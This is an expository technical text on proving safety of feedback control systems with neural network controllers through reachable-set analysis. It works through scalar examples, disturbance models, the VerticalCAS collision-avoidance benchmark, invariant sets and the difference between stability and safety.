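# Reachable sets of feedback systems with learned components: proving that every trajectory stays in a safe region

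## Feedback systems with learned components

A feedback system consists of a physical process and a controller that measures the process and acts on it, so that each action changes the next measurement. In a system with a learned component, a neural network does part of this work. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data. Researchers study networks that hold a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, fly quadrotors, and advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Papers call such systems "neural feedback loops", "neural network control systems" or "neural feedback systems", among other names. A safety proof shows that no run from the permitted starting states can ever enter a forbidden state. Such proofs usually use the system's reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given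 time.

### Plant, controller network and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Its state, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines the plant's future motion. For a car on a straight road, these numbers may be its position, speed and acceleration. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as a commanded acceleration. The disturbance w covers influences the controller cannot set, such as wind.

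Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe twelve plants on which verification tools are compared in a yearly friendly competition. One of them, TORA, is a cart that slides without friction while a spring ties it to a wall. Inside the cart a weight turns on an arm, and the controller steadies the cart by driving the arm. Four numbers make up the state, and their rates of change are

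x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u.

The controller here is a feedforward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector y by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function a to every entry of the result, giving a(Wy + b). The last layer usually omits the activation. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

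ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and on each region the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which is one reason going through them one by one soon becomes impractical. Other controllers use smooth activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or the hyperbolic tangent.

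These networks are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning. The cruise-control network in the competition has five layers of 20 neurons. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) tested controllers with 50 to 500 neurons and at most six hidden layers. Engineers obtain such a controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), by imitating a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, or by compressing a large lookup table. Dutta and colleagues point out that the training algorithms do not guarantee that the closed loop behaves correctly. Verification starts after training, when all weights are known and fixed.

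Joining the plant to the controller network N gives the closed loop. In discrete time, where t counts steps, its equation is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t)), w(t)), with w(t) in W.

The function f describes the plant, and W is the set of permitted disturbances. An initial state and a sequence of disturbances together determine one trajectory. Since many disturbances are possible, a single state has a set of possible successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition by having the next-state function return a set.

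*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the noise has known bounds but an unknown distribution. A safety proof must therefore hold for every noise sequence within those bounds, however unlikely. The model also includes measurement noise, so the network chooses its control input based on a slightly wrong version of the state.

### Continuous time and sample-and-hold

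Physical plants move continuously, and their natural description is a differential equation,

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x′ is the rate of change of the state. A controller on a digital computer cannot recompute its output at every instant. It reads the state at regular intervals of length τ, the control period, and keeps its output constant until the next reading:

u(t) = N(x(jτ)) for jτ ≤ t < (j+1)τ, j = 0, 1, 2, …

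Engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold. Throughout each control period, the plant moves under an input based on the reading taken at the start of that period. Dutta and colleagues' definition also assumes that the network computes its output instantly. The control period is 0.1 seconds for the competition's cruise controller and 0.5 or 1 second for the TORA controllers.

The delay can determine whether a loop is stable. Take the plant x′ = x + u with the rule u = −2x. With continuous control, the loop is x′ = −x, and every trajectory shrinks towards zero. Under sample-and-hold, the state after one period is x(τ) = (2 − e^τ)·x(0). For periods below about 1.1 seconds, the state shrinks from one reading to the next. With a period of 1.2 seconds, the factor is about −1.32, so the state overshoots zero and grows in magnitude by roughly a third each time. A stability proof for the continuous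 loop would therefore not apply to the sampled one. The difference also matters in practice. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax, one of the four tools in their competition, supports only continuous feedback and so analyses the benchmarks without sample-and-hold.

The forward Euler rule, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt, approximates the plant's differential equation in discrete steps by following the current rate of change for a short time Δt. A claim about this approximation covers only the start and end of each step, and it carries over to the original plant only with a bound on the approximation error.

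### Where learned parts enter

The controller is the most common learned component. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) also lists networks that estimate the state from sensor data while the system runs, and networks that model the plant.

Estimation becomes hard to analyse when the sensor is a camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes the loop as

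s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t)))),

where s is the state, P is the camera, which turns a state into an image, and C is a network that turns the image into a control input. A real camera yields one image at a time. It offers no formula through which an analyst could push a whole set of states, so the method trains a surrogate for P, a second network that produces images from states. The surrogate need not match the camera pixel by pixel; it has to match in those features of the image that change the controller's output. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the surrogate an additional input, a latent variable, so that one state can produce many images. The computed bounds then have to cover all of them.

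*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that roboticists increasingly use learned plant models in environments too complex for analytical modelling. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·M(x(t)), in which M is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses the term "neural feedback loop" for any loop in which a network serves as the controller, the plant model, or both.

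The controller network itself will run on the vehicle, so an analysis of its weights applies directly to the real component. A learned plant model or camera surrogate only approximates the real thing, so a proof about it holds for the real system only to the extent that the two agree. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) raised this problem early. They wrote in *Verisig* that one could in theory approximate the plant with a ReLU network and verify that approximation, but that it was unclear how its properties would relate to those of the actual plant.

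### Why many simulated runs are not a proof

Engineers can check a closed loop by simulating it many times. Akinwande and colleagues report that industry relies widely on such sampling because it scales well, but that it cannot give a formal guarantee. Each simulation covers one initial state and one disturbance sequence, whereas the safety claim covers infinitely many of both.

Even a large number of simulations can leave wide gaps between samples. In the cruise-control benchmark, four quantities vary at the start: the position and speed of each car. Suppose a collision occurred only when all four fell within some particular 1% of their ranges. Those starting states would make up one part in 100 million of the initial set, and a million random runs would have about a 99% chance of missing them. Disturbances add more quantities to sample. A benchmark with a control period of 0.2 seconds and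 a ten-second horizon (the length of time the claim covers) has 50 periods, so even a disturbance that changes only once per period adds 50 numbers.

If a million sampled runs all stay safe, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about three in a million runs drawn in the same way would fail. That may be all an engineer needs if the sampled runs resemble real use. It does not rule out failures caused by an adversary or by a combination of conditions that the sampling distribution hardly ever produces.

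Simulation is better suited to disproving a safety claim than to proving one, since a single unsafe run is enough. Searching for such a run is called falsification. Rounding errors could still make a simulated run enter the unsafe set when the exact solution does not. *Stochastic World Models* therefore specifies that any run entering the unsafe set is recomputed at higher precision. CORA, another of the competition's tools, rechecks violating runs with set-based methods because, as Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound".

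Samples can also be used in a proof. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a method that samples the initial set densely and then uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change, to cover the points in between. The guarantee depends on this bound, so if the bound is only estimated, the guarantee is no more reliable than the estimate.

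### Origins

Reachability analysis was first developed for plants without neural networks. Manganaris and colleagues cite Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) and, for hybrid systems, Alur and colleagues (1995). Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Tools such as Flow* and CORA followed in the 2010s. According to Everett, neural networks have been part of control research since the 1960s, with a surge of interest in the 1980s and 1990s. The push to verify networks came largely from image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a well-trained network misclassify it. These adversarial examples prompted many methods for verifying networks in isolation. Around 2018 and 2019, several groups combined network verification with reachability analysis. Xiang and colleagues computed boxes around a network's possible outputs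 and passed them to existing reachability tools. Ivanov and colleagues, whose tool is Verisig, rewrote sigmoid networks as hybrid systems, and Dutta and colleagues combined Flow* with their network analyser Sherlock. Ivanov and colleagues claimed to be the first to verify closed loops with deep networks as controllers. That claim needs some qualification, because Dutta and colleagues mention work by Scheibler and others on discretised plants with network controllers, as well as Xiang's on piecewise linear plants. The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on reached its eighth edition in 2026.

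### A scalar example

A loop with a single state variable is enough to show all the parts together:

- plant: x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)
- controller network: u = ReLU(−0.7x) − ReLU(0.7x)
- disturbance set: w in [−0.1, 0.1]
- initial set: x(0) in [−1, 1]
- safe region: x in [−1.2, 1.2]

This plant is unstable without control. With u = 0 and no disturbance, a state of 1 becomes 1.2 and then 1.44, which lies outside the safe region.

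The controller network has one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, whose weights are −0.7 and 0.7. The output layer adds the first neuron's value and subtracts the second's, and all biases are zero. For positive x the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7x, so u = −0.7x. For negative x the first gives −0.7x, a positive number, and the second gives 0, so again u = −0.7x. At x = 0 both are zero. The network thus equals −0.7x everywhere, and substituting this into the plant gives the closed loop:

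x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) + w(t) = 0.5x(t) + w(t).

Each step halves the state and then adds a disturbance w with |w| ≤ 0.1. Starting from x(0) = 1, the trajectory is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 with no disturbance and 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 with w = 0.1 at every step.

This network is designed to reduce to a straight line, so we can work out the loop's exact behaviour by hand and use it to check any computed answer. A trained network would hardly ever reduce this way. We can simplify 1.2x − 0.7x to 0.5x only because the network's input is the same x, at the same step, that the plant multiplies by 1.2.

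## What a reachable set contains

Each trajectory in the scalar example follows one initial state and one sequence of disturbances. The reachable set at a given time contains every state that at least one such trajectory can occupy at that time.

### The reachable set at a single time

Write φ(t; x₀, w) for the state of the closed loop at time t when it starts at x₀ and the disturbance follows the signal w. With initial set X₀ and disturbance set W, the reachable set at time t is

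R(t) = { φ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ in X₀, and w(s) in W for every s from 0 to t }.

A state belongs to R(t) if some initial state and some permitted signal w lead to it at time t. If R(t) lies inside the safe region, then every combination of initial state and permitted signal leads to a safe state at time t. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) define the set this way for continuous time in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*. They require w to be piecewise continuous, so it can jump only finitely many times in any finite interval.

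In discrete time the set follows from a recursion, which Everett and colleagues use as their definition:

R(0) = X₀, R(t+1) = { f(x, N(x), w) : x in R(t), w in W }.

The recursion works because the disturbance can take any value in W at each step, regardless of its earlier values. The current reachable set is therefore enough to determine the next one.

In the scalar loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), with |w| ≤ 0.1, suppose R(t) is the interval [−r, r]. The largest next state comes from x = r and w = 0.1, the smallest is its mirror image, and every value in between also occurs because 0.5x + w varies continuously with x and w. The radius therefore obeys r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.1. Starting from 1, it takes the values 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and tends to 0.2. In closed form,

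r(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5^t.

At radius 0.2, halving removes 0.1 and the disturbance adds 0.1, so the two effects balance. For loops with trained networks, Everett et al. and Jafarpour et al. both call computing the exact reachable sets intractable, and they compute larger sets that contain them.

### The reachable tube

The reachable set at the horizon T contains only the states the system can be in at time T. The reachable tube also covers the states it can pass through on the way, because it is the union of R(t) over all times from 0 to T. In the scalar example, each set lies inside the earlier ones, so the tube is the initial set [−1, 1] for every T.

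The distinction matters more when the system travels. For example, a cart that starts between 0 and 1 metre along a line and moves forward at 10 metres per second has a reachable set of [10, 11] after one second and a tube of [0, 11] over that second. An obstacle between 4 and 6 metres touches neither the initial set nor the set after one second, yet every trajectory runs through it. Under sample-and-hold control, the plant also moves between readings, so sets computed only at the reading times can miss a collision.

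Analysts of continuous-time plants compute two kinds of set. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) divides the horizon into N equal steps. It computes one set for each grid time and an inflated set for each interval between them. The inflated sets together cover the tube, and the error of both kinds of set shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

A tube does not specify when the system can be in each state, so an analyst needs the individual sets R(t) to show that a vehicle is in a goal region at time T or that it avoids a moving obstacle.

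### Backward reachable sets

One can also start from a set A of target states and ask which initial states lead into it. The backward reachable set for time t is

B(t) = { x₀ : φ(t; x₀, w) is in A for at least one permitted signal w }.

Either the forward or the backward set can be used to check safety, because R(t) intersects A exactly when X₀ intersects B(t). Both statements mean that some initial state and some permitted signal lead into A at time t. In the scalar example, the unsafe set is |x| > 1.2. The states that disturbances can carry into it are those with |x| > 2.2 one step earlier, |x| > 4.2 two steps earlier, and |x| > 8.2 three steps earlier. The threshold keeps growing, so the initial set [−1, 1] does not intersect the backward reachable set at any horizon.

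The term "backward reachable set" has several meanings, depending on whether the control input is already fixed. Rober, Everett and How (2022) distinguish two of them in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*. Their backreachable set contains the states from which some control input within the actuator's limits leads to the target, and their backprojection set contains the states from which the control input the network computes leads to the target.

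The backreachable set can be much larger than the backprojection set. Suppose the scalar plant has no disturbance and the actuator can deliver any u between −2 and 2. The one-step backreachable set of |x| > 1.2 then contains every state, since even from x = 0 the input u = 2 moves the system to 2. The backprojection set contains only the states with |x| > 2.4. If the target is an obstacle, the loop is safe when the initial set does not intersect any of the obstacle's backprojection sets. The set B(t) above is a backprojection set with disturbances added.

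When no controller has been chosen, the reachable set depends on the order of "for all" and "there exists" in the conditions on inputs and disturbances. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, treat two cases. For an unsafe target, they look for the states from which, for every input, some disturbance drives the system into the target. For a goal, they look for the states from which a single input drives the system into the target under every disturbance.

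A one-step plant shows why the order matters. Let the next state be u + w, where u and w can each be −1 or 1, and let the target be 0. For every u, choosing w = −u reaches the target, but no single w reaches it for every u.

Competing inputs can also make the set for a time interval larger than the union of the sets for the single times in it, as Wetzlinger and Althoff note. Suppose a train must cross a road and its driver can choose between two speeds. The train will certainly be on the crossing at some time in the next minute, but there may be no single moment when it would be there whichever speed the driver chose. With a trained network in the loop, u is no longer free. Only the disturbance signal remains, so the set for the interval is again the union of the sets for single times.

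### What the initial set and the disturbance set represent

The initial set describes what is uncertain at the start. Jafarpour and colleagues say it can mean either that the system may start in different places or that it starts in one place known only approximately from the vehicle's localisation. Uncertainty after the start goes in the disturbance set, where they include outside forces and errors in the plant model. Bounded measurement noise also belongs in this set.

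Sensor error reaches the plant through the network. If the scalar controller reads x + v instead of x, its output is −0.7(x + v), and the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.7v(t) + w(t).

A sensor error of |v| ≤ 0.05 adds at most 0.035 per step and raises the long-run radius from 0.2 to 0.27. A controller that reacts more strongly to its input would amplify the same error more.

An error in the initial state and a disturbance of the same size have very different effects. For the scalar loop, the radius splits into two parts:

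r(t) = 0.5^t · r(0) + 0.2 · (1 − 0.5^t).

The first part comes from the initial set and shrinks towards zero, while the second comes from the disturbance and grows towards a radius of 0.2, twice the largest disturbance at a single step, 0.1. If the loop multiplied the state by 0.9 at each step instead of 0.5, the second part would grow towards a radius of 1. Wetzlinger and Althoff can compute the two parts separately because the plants they study are linear. A loop with a ReLU or sigmoid network generally does not split this way.

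Repeated disturbances also enlarge the search. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add a new perturbation to the plant's rate of change at every step. A verifier must then cover every combination of an initial state and the perturbations at all T steps.

Ten of the twelve benchmarks in the yearly competition avoid this difficulty because only their initial state varies. The exceptions are a small wheeled vehicle, which the organisers call the unicycle, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

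### Constant and time-varying disturbances

A bound such as |w| ≤ 0.1 does not specify whether w may change over time. Wind gusts change from second to second, while an error in a vehicle's assumed mass stays the same throughout a run. The reachable sets for the two cases can differ even when the bound is identical.

Suppose the scalar controller has weights of −1.7 and 1.7 instead of −0.7 and 0.7. Its output is then −1.7x, and the closed loop is

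x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) + w(t), with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The state still halves at each step but now also changes sign. If w stays at 0.1, a trajectory from zero runs 0, 0.1, 0.05, 0.075, 0.0625 and settles at 0.1/1.5, about 0.067. If w alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the trajectory runs 0, 0.1, −0.15, 0.175, −0.1875 and approaches an oscillation between −0.2 and 0.2, because each disturbance pushes the state in the direction it is already moving. If the safe region is |x| ≤ 0.15, a loop that starts at zero is safe under every constant disturbance but leaves the region when w alternates.

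For a loop x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t) with |a| < 1 and |w| ≤ d, the long-run radius is d/|1 − a| for constant disturbances and d/(1 − |a|) for varying ones. These are equal when a ≥ 0. Testing the original loop, with a = 0.5 and d = 0.1, using only constant disturbances would therefore give the correct radius of 0.2. With a = −0.5, the correct radius is still 0.2, but the same tests would understate it by a factor of three.

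The gap can be even larger for oscillating plants. A weight on a frictionless spring obeys x″ = −x + w, where w is the applied force. If the weight starts at rest at zero, a constant force of 0.1 moves it no further than 0.2. If a force of the same strength reverses at the end of each swing, each swing ends 0.2 further from zero than the last. After ten swings the weight is 2 away from where it started, and the distance keeps growing.

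The recursion for R(t) lets w take a new value at each step, so it gives the reachable sets for varying disturbances. A constant disturbance is a special case, so a safety proof for varying disturbances also holds for constant ones, but a proof for constant disturbances does not necessarily hold for varying ones. An analyst who knows that w is constant can add it to the state as an extra variable with w(t+1) = w(t), which usually gives smaller sets.

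JuliaReach, one of the competition's four tools, uses this approach for the unicycle. The unicycle's speed obeys x₄′ = u₁ + w, where w is an error of at most 0.0001. Sasaki and colleagues give the range of w without saying whether it may vary, and report that JuliaReach models it as a constant with an uncertain initial value. JuliaReach's proof for this benchmark therefore covers only constant errors. A tool that lets w vary proves a stronger claim, though the difference may be slight with so small an error.

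How the disturbance moves within a very short step matters much less. The derivation in *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) first lets the input change only between short intervals, then shrinks the intervals to zero to cover arbitrary variation. Wetzlinger and Althoff approximate the true set from inside using inputs that are constant within each step, and the error vanishes as the steps get shorter.

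### A benchmark in which the disturbance set decides the verdict

The collision-avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS shows how much this choice can matter. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* as an open-source imitation of an early version of ACAS Xa, a system that advises pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend. The original logic is a table of scores for every advisory in 36.4 million discrete states. Nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, replace the table and cut storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. Their advisories match the table's 94.9% of the time.

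The state consists of the intruder's altitude h relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the own aircraft's climb rate v, the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second the network issues an advisory, and the pilot responds with an acceleration a. Over the next second,

h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − 0.5a(k), v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k),

with distances in feet and times in seconds. The pilot's choice of a is the disturbance, and the permitted values depend on the network's output. With g = 32.2 ft/s², "clear of conflict" permits −g/8, 0 or g/8. "Do not descend" and the ordinary climb advisory permit g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, and a strengthened climb permits only g/3. If the advisory repeats and the aircraft already complies with it, the acceleration is zero.

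The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the own aircraft, which is descending towards it at one of four rates. The specification requires a height difference of more than 100 feet at each of the first ten steps, for every choice the pilot can make. During these steps the aircraft are at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation means that the height difference is dangerously small, not that the aircraft have nearly collided.

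Some tools cannot efficiently follow every choice the pilot could make, so the competition allows two simplified versions: the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA returned the following verdicts.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
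| −22.5 | proved safe | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

CROWN-Reach, which bounds the networks by a different method, gives the same eight verdicts. At −22.5, the two columns have the same plant, networks and initial set, and differ only in the pilot's acceleration.

A difference of 1.35 ft/s² in acceleration can change whether a trajectory is safe. Suppose the network issues "do not descend" or an ordinary climb advisory for the first three seconds, and the intruder starts 129 feet below. With the middle acceleration of 9.4 ft/s², the height difference shrinks to 102.8 feet at the second step and then grows again. With the lowest permitted value of 8.05 ft/s², it falls to 97.7 feet at the third step.

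At −25.5, no advisory could have prevented the violation. Even if the pilot accelerated upwards from the first second at g/3, the largest value any advisory permits, the height difference would be 99.5 feet at the second step. This initial state belongs to the first kind of backward set that Wetzlinger and Althoff describe, which contains the states that cannot avoid the unsafe target whatever the input. This violation comes from the plant and the choice of initial set, so retraining the networks would not remove it.

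A violation in any simplified version refutes the full specification, because each version represents behaviour the full specification allows. A proof for one version doesn't cover the pilot's other choices, and ten steps with up to three accelerations each give as many as 59,049 sequences. Even a proof for the "worst" version is limited in this way, because that version picks the acceleration that is worst for the coming second, and a different choice might lead the network to issue a less helpful advisory later. JuliaReach's developers ran only the middle version, so their results list −22.5 as verified although the full specification fails there.

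When Julian and Kochenderfer designed the original table, they gave the middle acceleration a probability of one half and each extreme a quarter. Three lowest accelerations in a row then have a probability of 1 in 64, but the reachable set includes that sequence however unlikely it is. For their safety analysis, they replaced the probabilities with ranges of accelerations and widened the ranges until they could no longer prove safety. The analysis therefore produces the disturbance set as a result, which shows how far a pilot may deviate before the safety guarantee no longer holds.

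They also examined pilots who respond late, a case the competition's version leaves out. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that a pilot may even be accelerating against the advisory when it arrives. At −19.5, the only climb rate proved safe in both versions, a one-second delay is enough to violate the specification. If the pilot keeps descending at a steady rate for the first second and then accelerates upwards at g/3, an intruder that started 129 feet below is only 95.4 feet below at the second step.

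## What it means to stay in the safe region

The VerticalCAS specification forbids certain height differences at ten successive steps and demands nothing else. Specifications of this form are safety claims. For a safe region S and a horizon T, the claim is

R(t) ⊆ S for every t from 0 to T,

where ⊆ means "lies inside". Equivalently, no reachable set shares a state with the unsafe set U, the complement of S:

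R(t) ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T.

If S does not change over time, both conditions mean that the reachable tube lies in S. Akinwande and colleagues let the unsafe set change from step to step to account for moving obstacles.

### Safety, reach and reach-avoid

A system can satisfy a safety claim without doing anything useful. For example, a cart that never moves avoids every obstacle further along its track. A reach claim requires the system to get to a goal set G, and a reach-avoid claim requires it to get there without entering the unsafe set. Jafarpour and colleagues study a version they call the target-avoid problem, in which the reachable set R(T) must lie inside G and R(t) must not intersect the unsafe set at any time t up to T.

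This version requires every trajectory to be in the goal at the same time T. It is a weaker claim that each trajectory enters the goal at some time of its own. Suppose a cart moves forward 1 metre per step, starts anywhere between 0 and 3 metres, and has the stretch from 5 to 6 metres as its goal. Every trajectory passes through the goal. But the reachable set is always 3 metres long, so it never fits into a goal of 1 metre. The two claims differ only in the order of their conditions:

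- for every trajectory there is a time t at which x(t) is in G (true for the cart);
- there is a time t at which x(t) is in G for every trajectory (false for the cart).

Akinwande and colleagues use a definition between these two, in which the arrival time may depend on the initial state but must be the same for all disturbances. For example, a cart might start at 0 and move 1 or 2 metres at each step, depending on the disturbance, with positions 4 and 5 as its goal. It can't jump over both positions, so every trajectory enters the goal. But after t steps the cart can be at any whole number of metres from t to 2t, and there is no t for which all of these positions are in the goal, so the loop fails their reach condition.

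Their verification procedure looks for a single time at which the enclosure of the whole reachable set lies in G. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The procedure would be inconclusive for the first cart, although that cart meets their definition. An analyst could still prove the claim by splitting the initial set into three 1-metre pieces, which exactly fill the goal at steps 5, 4 and 3 respectively.

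Reaching a goal also differs from staying in it. Every trajectory of the first cart leaves the goal again. A proof that R(T) lies in G shows that every trajectory is in G at step T, but not that it is still there at step T + 1.

### Finite and unlimited horizons

A proof for a finite horizon can be correct and still say little about what happens afterwards. Consider the loop

x(t+1) = 1.02x(t), with x(0) in [−1, 1],

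and the safe region [−1.2, 1.2]. The reachable set at step t is [−1.02^t, 1.02^t]. Its radius is about 1.195 at step nine and about 1.219 at step ten, so the loop is safe for nine steps and leaves the safe region at the tenth. A longer horizon does not remove the problem. With a factor of 1.001 instead of 1.02, the first violation comes at step 183, and a proof for 100 steps would give no warning of it.

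Proving safety over a finite horizon is enough when the task itself ends, as an aircraft encounter does. But a cruise controller may run for hours, and with a control period of 0.1 seconds, each hour contains 36,000 steps. For such systems, an analyst would like to prove safety for all future time. Computing reachable sets one after another cannot prove this without a further argument that covers all the remaining steps.

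### Invariant sets and the induction argument

Invariant sets supply this argument. A set I is invariant if

f(x, N(x), w) is in I for every x in I and every w in W.

Suppose an invariant set I contains the initial set and lies inside the safe region, so that X₀ ⊆ I ⊆ S. Then the loop is safe for all time, which we can prove by induction. At step 0, R(0) = X₀ lies in I. If R(t) lies in I, then every state in R(t+1) is the successor of some state in I under some permitted disturbance, so it lies in I too, because I is invariant. Every reachable set therefore lies in I and hence in S.

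For the scalar loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) with |w| ≤ 0.1, an interval [−r, r] is invariant if 0.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, which holds for every r ≥ 0.2. The initial set [−1, 1] is therefore invariant, and since it lies inside the safe region [−1.2, 1.2], the loop stays safe for all time. If the disturbance bound is d instead of 0.1, the safe region is invariant when 0.5 · 1.2 + d ≤ 1.2, so the largest disturbance the loop can tolerate is d = 0.6. For the loop with factor 1.02, no interval [−r, r] with r > 0 is invariant, because 1.02r is larger than r.

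The safe region often cannot serve as the invariant set because it contains states from which the loop can later become unsafe, and an invariant set must exclude all of them. For example, the VerticalCAS start at −25.5 ft/s with the intruder 129 feet below is a safe state, but no advisory can prevent a violation from there.

Whenever a loop is safe for all time, the union of all its reachable sets is a suitable invariant set. It contains X₀, lies in S, and contains the successors of all its members, but it can be hard to describe. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) restates the known result that the reachable sets of a stable linear system grow towards the smallest invariant set but may never reach it in finitely many steps. If the scalar loop starts at exactly zero, the radii are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, never reaching 0.2. But if someone guesses the interval [−0.2,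 0.2], a one-line calculation confirms that it is invariant.

The guessed set must itself be invariant. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) points out that a close approximation to an invariant set, or a subset of one, need not be invariant. For example, the interval [−0.19, 0.19] lies just inside the smallest invariant interval of the scalar loop, but it is not invariant, because a disturbance of 0.1 moves the state from 0.19 to 0.195.

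### Sets that trajectories leave and re-enter

A set can help prove safety even if trajectories leave it for a while. Let C be a set that contains X₀, and let C₁, C₂, …, C_k be enclosures of the states the loop can reach from C after 1, 2, …, k steps. If C and all of these enclosures lie in S, and C_k lies inside C, the loop is safe for all time. Every trajectory starts in C, stays in S for k steps and is then back in C, so the same argument applies again.

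A loop with two state variables and no disturbance shows what this adds:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t).

Let C be the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. C is not invariant, since its corner (1, 1) moves to (2.5, 0.5). For trajectories that start in C, the largest possible values of |x₁| over the next five steps are 2.5, 2.25, 1.625, 1.0625 and about 0.66, while |x₂| halves at each step. After five steps every trajectory is back in C, so |x₁| ≤ 2.5 for all time from every starting state in C.

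The argument fails if the later set covers only trajectories that began in the initial set. In the loop with factor 1.02, suppose a coarse method encloses R(1) = [−1.02, 1.02] in E(1) = [−1.1, 1.1]. A more precise method then works directly from the initial set and finds that R(2) is about [−1.04, 1.04]. This lies inside E(1), but it does not prove that trajectories stay in E(1), and some leave the safe region at step ten. E(1) contains states between 1.02 and 1.1 that the loop cannot reach at step one, and the second computation did not cover their successors. The next set computed from all of E(1) is [−1.122, 1.122], which is not inside E(1).

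This error is easy to make because working from the initial set can give tighter enclosures. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) compares enclosures computed one step at a time with enclosures computed over several steps at once. The multi-step enclosures are tighter because they avoid adding a new error at every step, but they take more computation. An analyst can use several steps at once in an induction argument as long as the computation starts from the entire set C. The algorithm in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does this for camera-based controllers. It computes each new group of steps from the whole previous enclosure and stops early if the enclosures settle into an invariant set.

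*Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* relaxes invariance further by using recurrent sets, which trajectories may leave as long as they keep coming back. This does not guarantee safety, because a trajectory might cross the unsafe set while it is outside the recurrent set. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) notes that recurrence alone does not limit how far trajectories travel between visits, so it adds a time limit τ for the return. This makes it possible to bound the distance when the set is compact (closed and bounded).

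### Stability and safety

Control engineers often prove that a loop is stable, which is a different property from safety. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions for an equilibrium at x = 0, a state the loop never leaves if it starts there. The equilibrium is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that trajectories starting within δ of zero always stay within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which the trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

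The loop with two variables is asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction is the whole plane. Starting from (0, 1), its states are

(0, 1), (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125), (1, 0.0625), …

The second variable pushes the first up to 2 before both converge to zero. If the safe region is |x₁| ≤ 1.5, this trajectory leaves it after one step, even though it converges. *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (2018) studies such temporary deviations, which arise from the initial state without any outside disturbance.

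If the safe region surrounds the equilibrium, stability guarantees that some small initial set is safe. In this example, the trajectory starting at (0, 0.75) peaks at exactly 1.5. The guarantee may not cover the initial set in the specification.

A safe loop need not be asymptotically stable. Under x(t+1) = −x(t), every trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] stays in that interval, but unless it starts at 0, it alternates between two values forever.

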